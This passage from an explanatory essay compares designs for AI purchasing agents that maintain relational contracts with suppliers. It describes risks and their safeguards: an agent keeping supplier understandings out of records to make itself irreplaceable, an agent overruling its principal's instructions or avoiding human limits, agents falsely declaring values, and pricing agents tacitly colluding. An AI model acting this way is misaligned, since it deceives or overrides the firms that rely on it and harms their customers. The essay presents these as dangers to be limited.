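The record should therefore belong to the manufacturer, which can't easily become another company and will outlast several AI models. This also reduces the risk that an agent given its own future will protect its position at the principal's expense. For example, a purchasing agent could keep its understanding with the supplier out of the files to make itself irreplaceable. Su accepts that such a design has to limit these incentives.

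### Exchanging commitments

If both firms use agents, the agents might commit themselves to each other directly. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate only if it shows that the other will cooperate too. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which no supplier could read this way.

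Edelman and colleagues propose that agents built on language models exchange commitments to values. Each side can then understand what the other's agent cares about and predict how it will behave in many situations, including ones that neither side listed. The manufacturer's agent might say that it doesn't take advantage of a partner's bad month, and the supplier's agent that it doesn't take advantage of a shortage. If a fire then closed the supplier's workshop for two weeks, each would have a fair idea of how the other would respond. The agents could also check whether they could justify each proposed deal to both firms.

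Any agent can say these things, however, and Edelman and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from falsely claiming principles. Xie's model includes a partial answer, in which an agent proves that its offers come from a rule it can't override. For example, the manufacturer could have a third party certify that its agent will never offer less than $230,000. In one of Xie's numerical examples, such proof leads the seller to restrain its prices and the buyer to drop its stricter demands. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before subtracting the cost of the proof. But a proof covers only what someone has turned into a precise rule, such as a minimum price, so it can't guarantee that an agent won't take advantage of a bad month.

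Two honest agents with the same rule can still fail to agree. Suppose both accept that the manufacturer should keep 15% of what the batch is worth to it. The supplier's agent estimates that value at $320,000 and asks for $272,000. The manufacturer's agent estimates it at $300,000 and won't pay more than $255,000. Xie shows that this happens whenever both agents use the same rule and the seller's estimate is higher. The supplier could easily mistake the refusal for bad faith, so the agents should compare their estimates before either concludes that the other has broken its word.

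### Tested designs and proposals

| Design | Where the weight comes from | Who can inspect it | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship in the score | Estimated effect of an offer on later profit | Anyone with the formula | Wrong estimates, exploitation of forgiving suppliers | Xie's mathematical model, without data |
| Norms | Predicted disapproval or an imagined agreement | Hard for anyone to inspect | Misses what is particular to two firms | Proposal |
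| Conditional complier | The written contract | Both firms | Squeezes at renewal, leaves after an accident | Tested in simulated contracts by Sajja and colleagues |
| Charter | Rules the manager has written | The manager, and the supplier if shown | Goes out of date | Proposal based on how firms use contracts |
| Limits | A person's judgement | Managers and auditors | The agent avoids them, or the person approves without reading | Proposal, though firms already use limits by contract size |
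| Identity and records | Future dealings | Anyone with access to the records | New identities, false records, self-protection | Su's simulation and model tests, without suppliers |
| Exchanged commitments | Values the agents declare | The other agent, in part | False claims | Proposal |

The conditional complier has had the most direct test, since its partners could break the contract and sometimes did. But it takes less account of relational value than the other designs do. An experimenter could test the charter and the limits by running the same agent with and without them in a simulated renewal.

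A firm can combine these designs. A charter could supply the unwritten terms that the conditional complier lacks, and a person could decide the cases the charter doesn't cover.

### Dangers the designs share

A supplier that learns what an agent counts as goodwill can fake it, for example by calling an ordinary delivery "rushed" or offering favours that cost it nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Michael Spence's theory of signals, in which a qualification is evidence of ability if less able people find it much harder to get. By the same reasoning, a favour is good evidence of goodwill if a supplier with no interest in future orders would not find it worth the expense. By this test, rushing a job in a busy month is good evidence, unlike a friendly message. The agent should count only favours that the factory confirms, and value them by what a delay would have cost.

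This won't stop a supplier that does real favours for two years so it can cheat on one large order. The manufacturer can limit the loss by keeping advance payments small, however good the supplier's record is.

An agent might also invoke the relationship to overrule its own principal. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant trying to infer someone's "true" values without constraints may project its own interpretation onto them. If the manager writes, "I know about the rushed orders, take the $60,000", the agent may give its estimate of the loss once and should then do as she says. "Renew at the lowest price" is less clear, because she may not have been thinking of the favours. The manufacturer could let the agent give up as much as $2,000 on its own judgement if it reports the reason, and require it to ask before giving up more. That cap would also limit the damage if the agent's provider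 had a financial interest in one of the sellers.

Agents that rely on past dealings tend to favour suppliers that have a history with the firm, because a newcomer has done no favours and has no charter. Hadfield and Koh cite research suggesting that long records can lead traders to concentrate inefficiently on a few agents with good records. Suppose a rival offers the same part for $250,000 a batch and would provide favours worth $7,000 a month. The present supplier charges $10,000 more for favours worth only $3,000 more, so the manufacturer would save $7,000 a month by switching, before any cost of the change. An agent that credited the present supplier with its full $10,000 of favours and the newcomer with none would rate the two equally. Small trial orders would let newcomers show what they can do.

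Collusion is harder to deal with, because a cartel is also a relational contract. The value of future dealings can stop two competing manufacturers from undercutting each other, just as it keeps the supplier rushing orders. Memory, patience and credible promises make both arrangements more stable. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high in repeated games without being told to collude, and that there is also evidence of this from German petrol stations after 2017.

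The manufacturer can forbid its agent to use any of these designs with competitors, and it can log every message so that a regulator could read them. The rule is harder to apply when a supplier also competes with the manufacturer in selling finished products, or when rivals buy their agents from the same company. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell agents that are good at sustaining high prices with each other. Each buyer would have a reason to want such an agent, and the buyers' customers would pay the higher prices.
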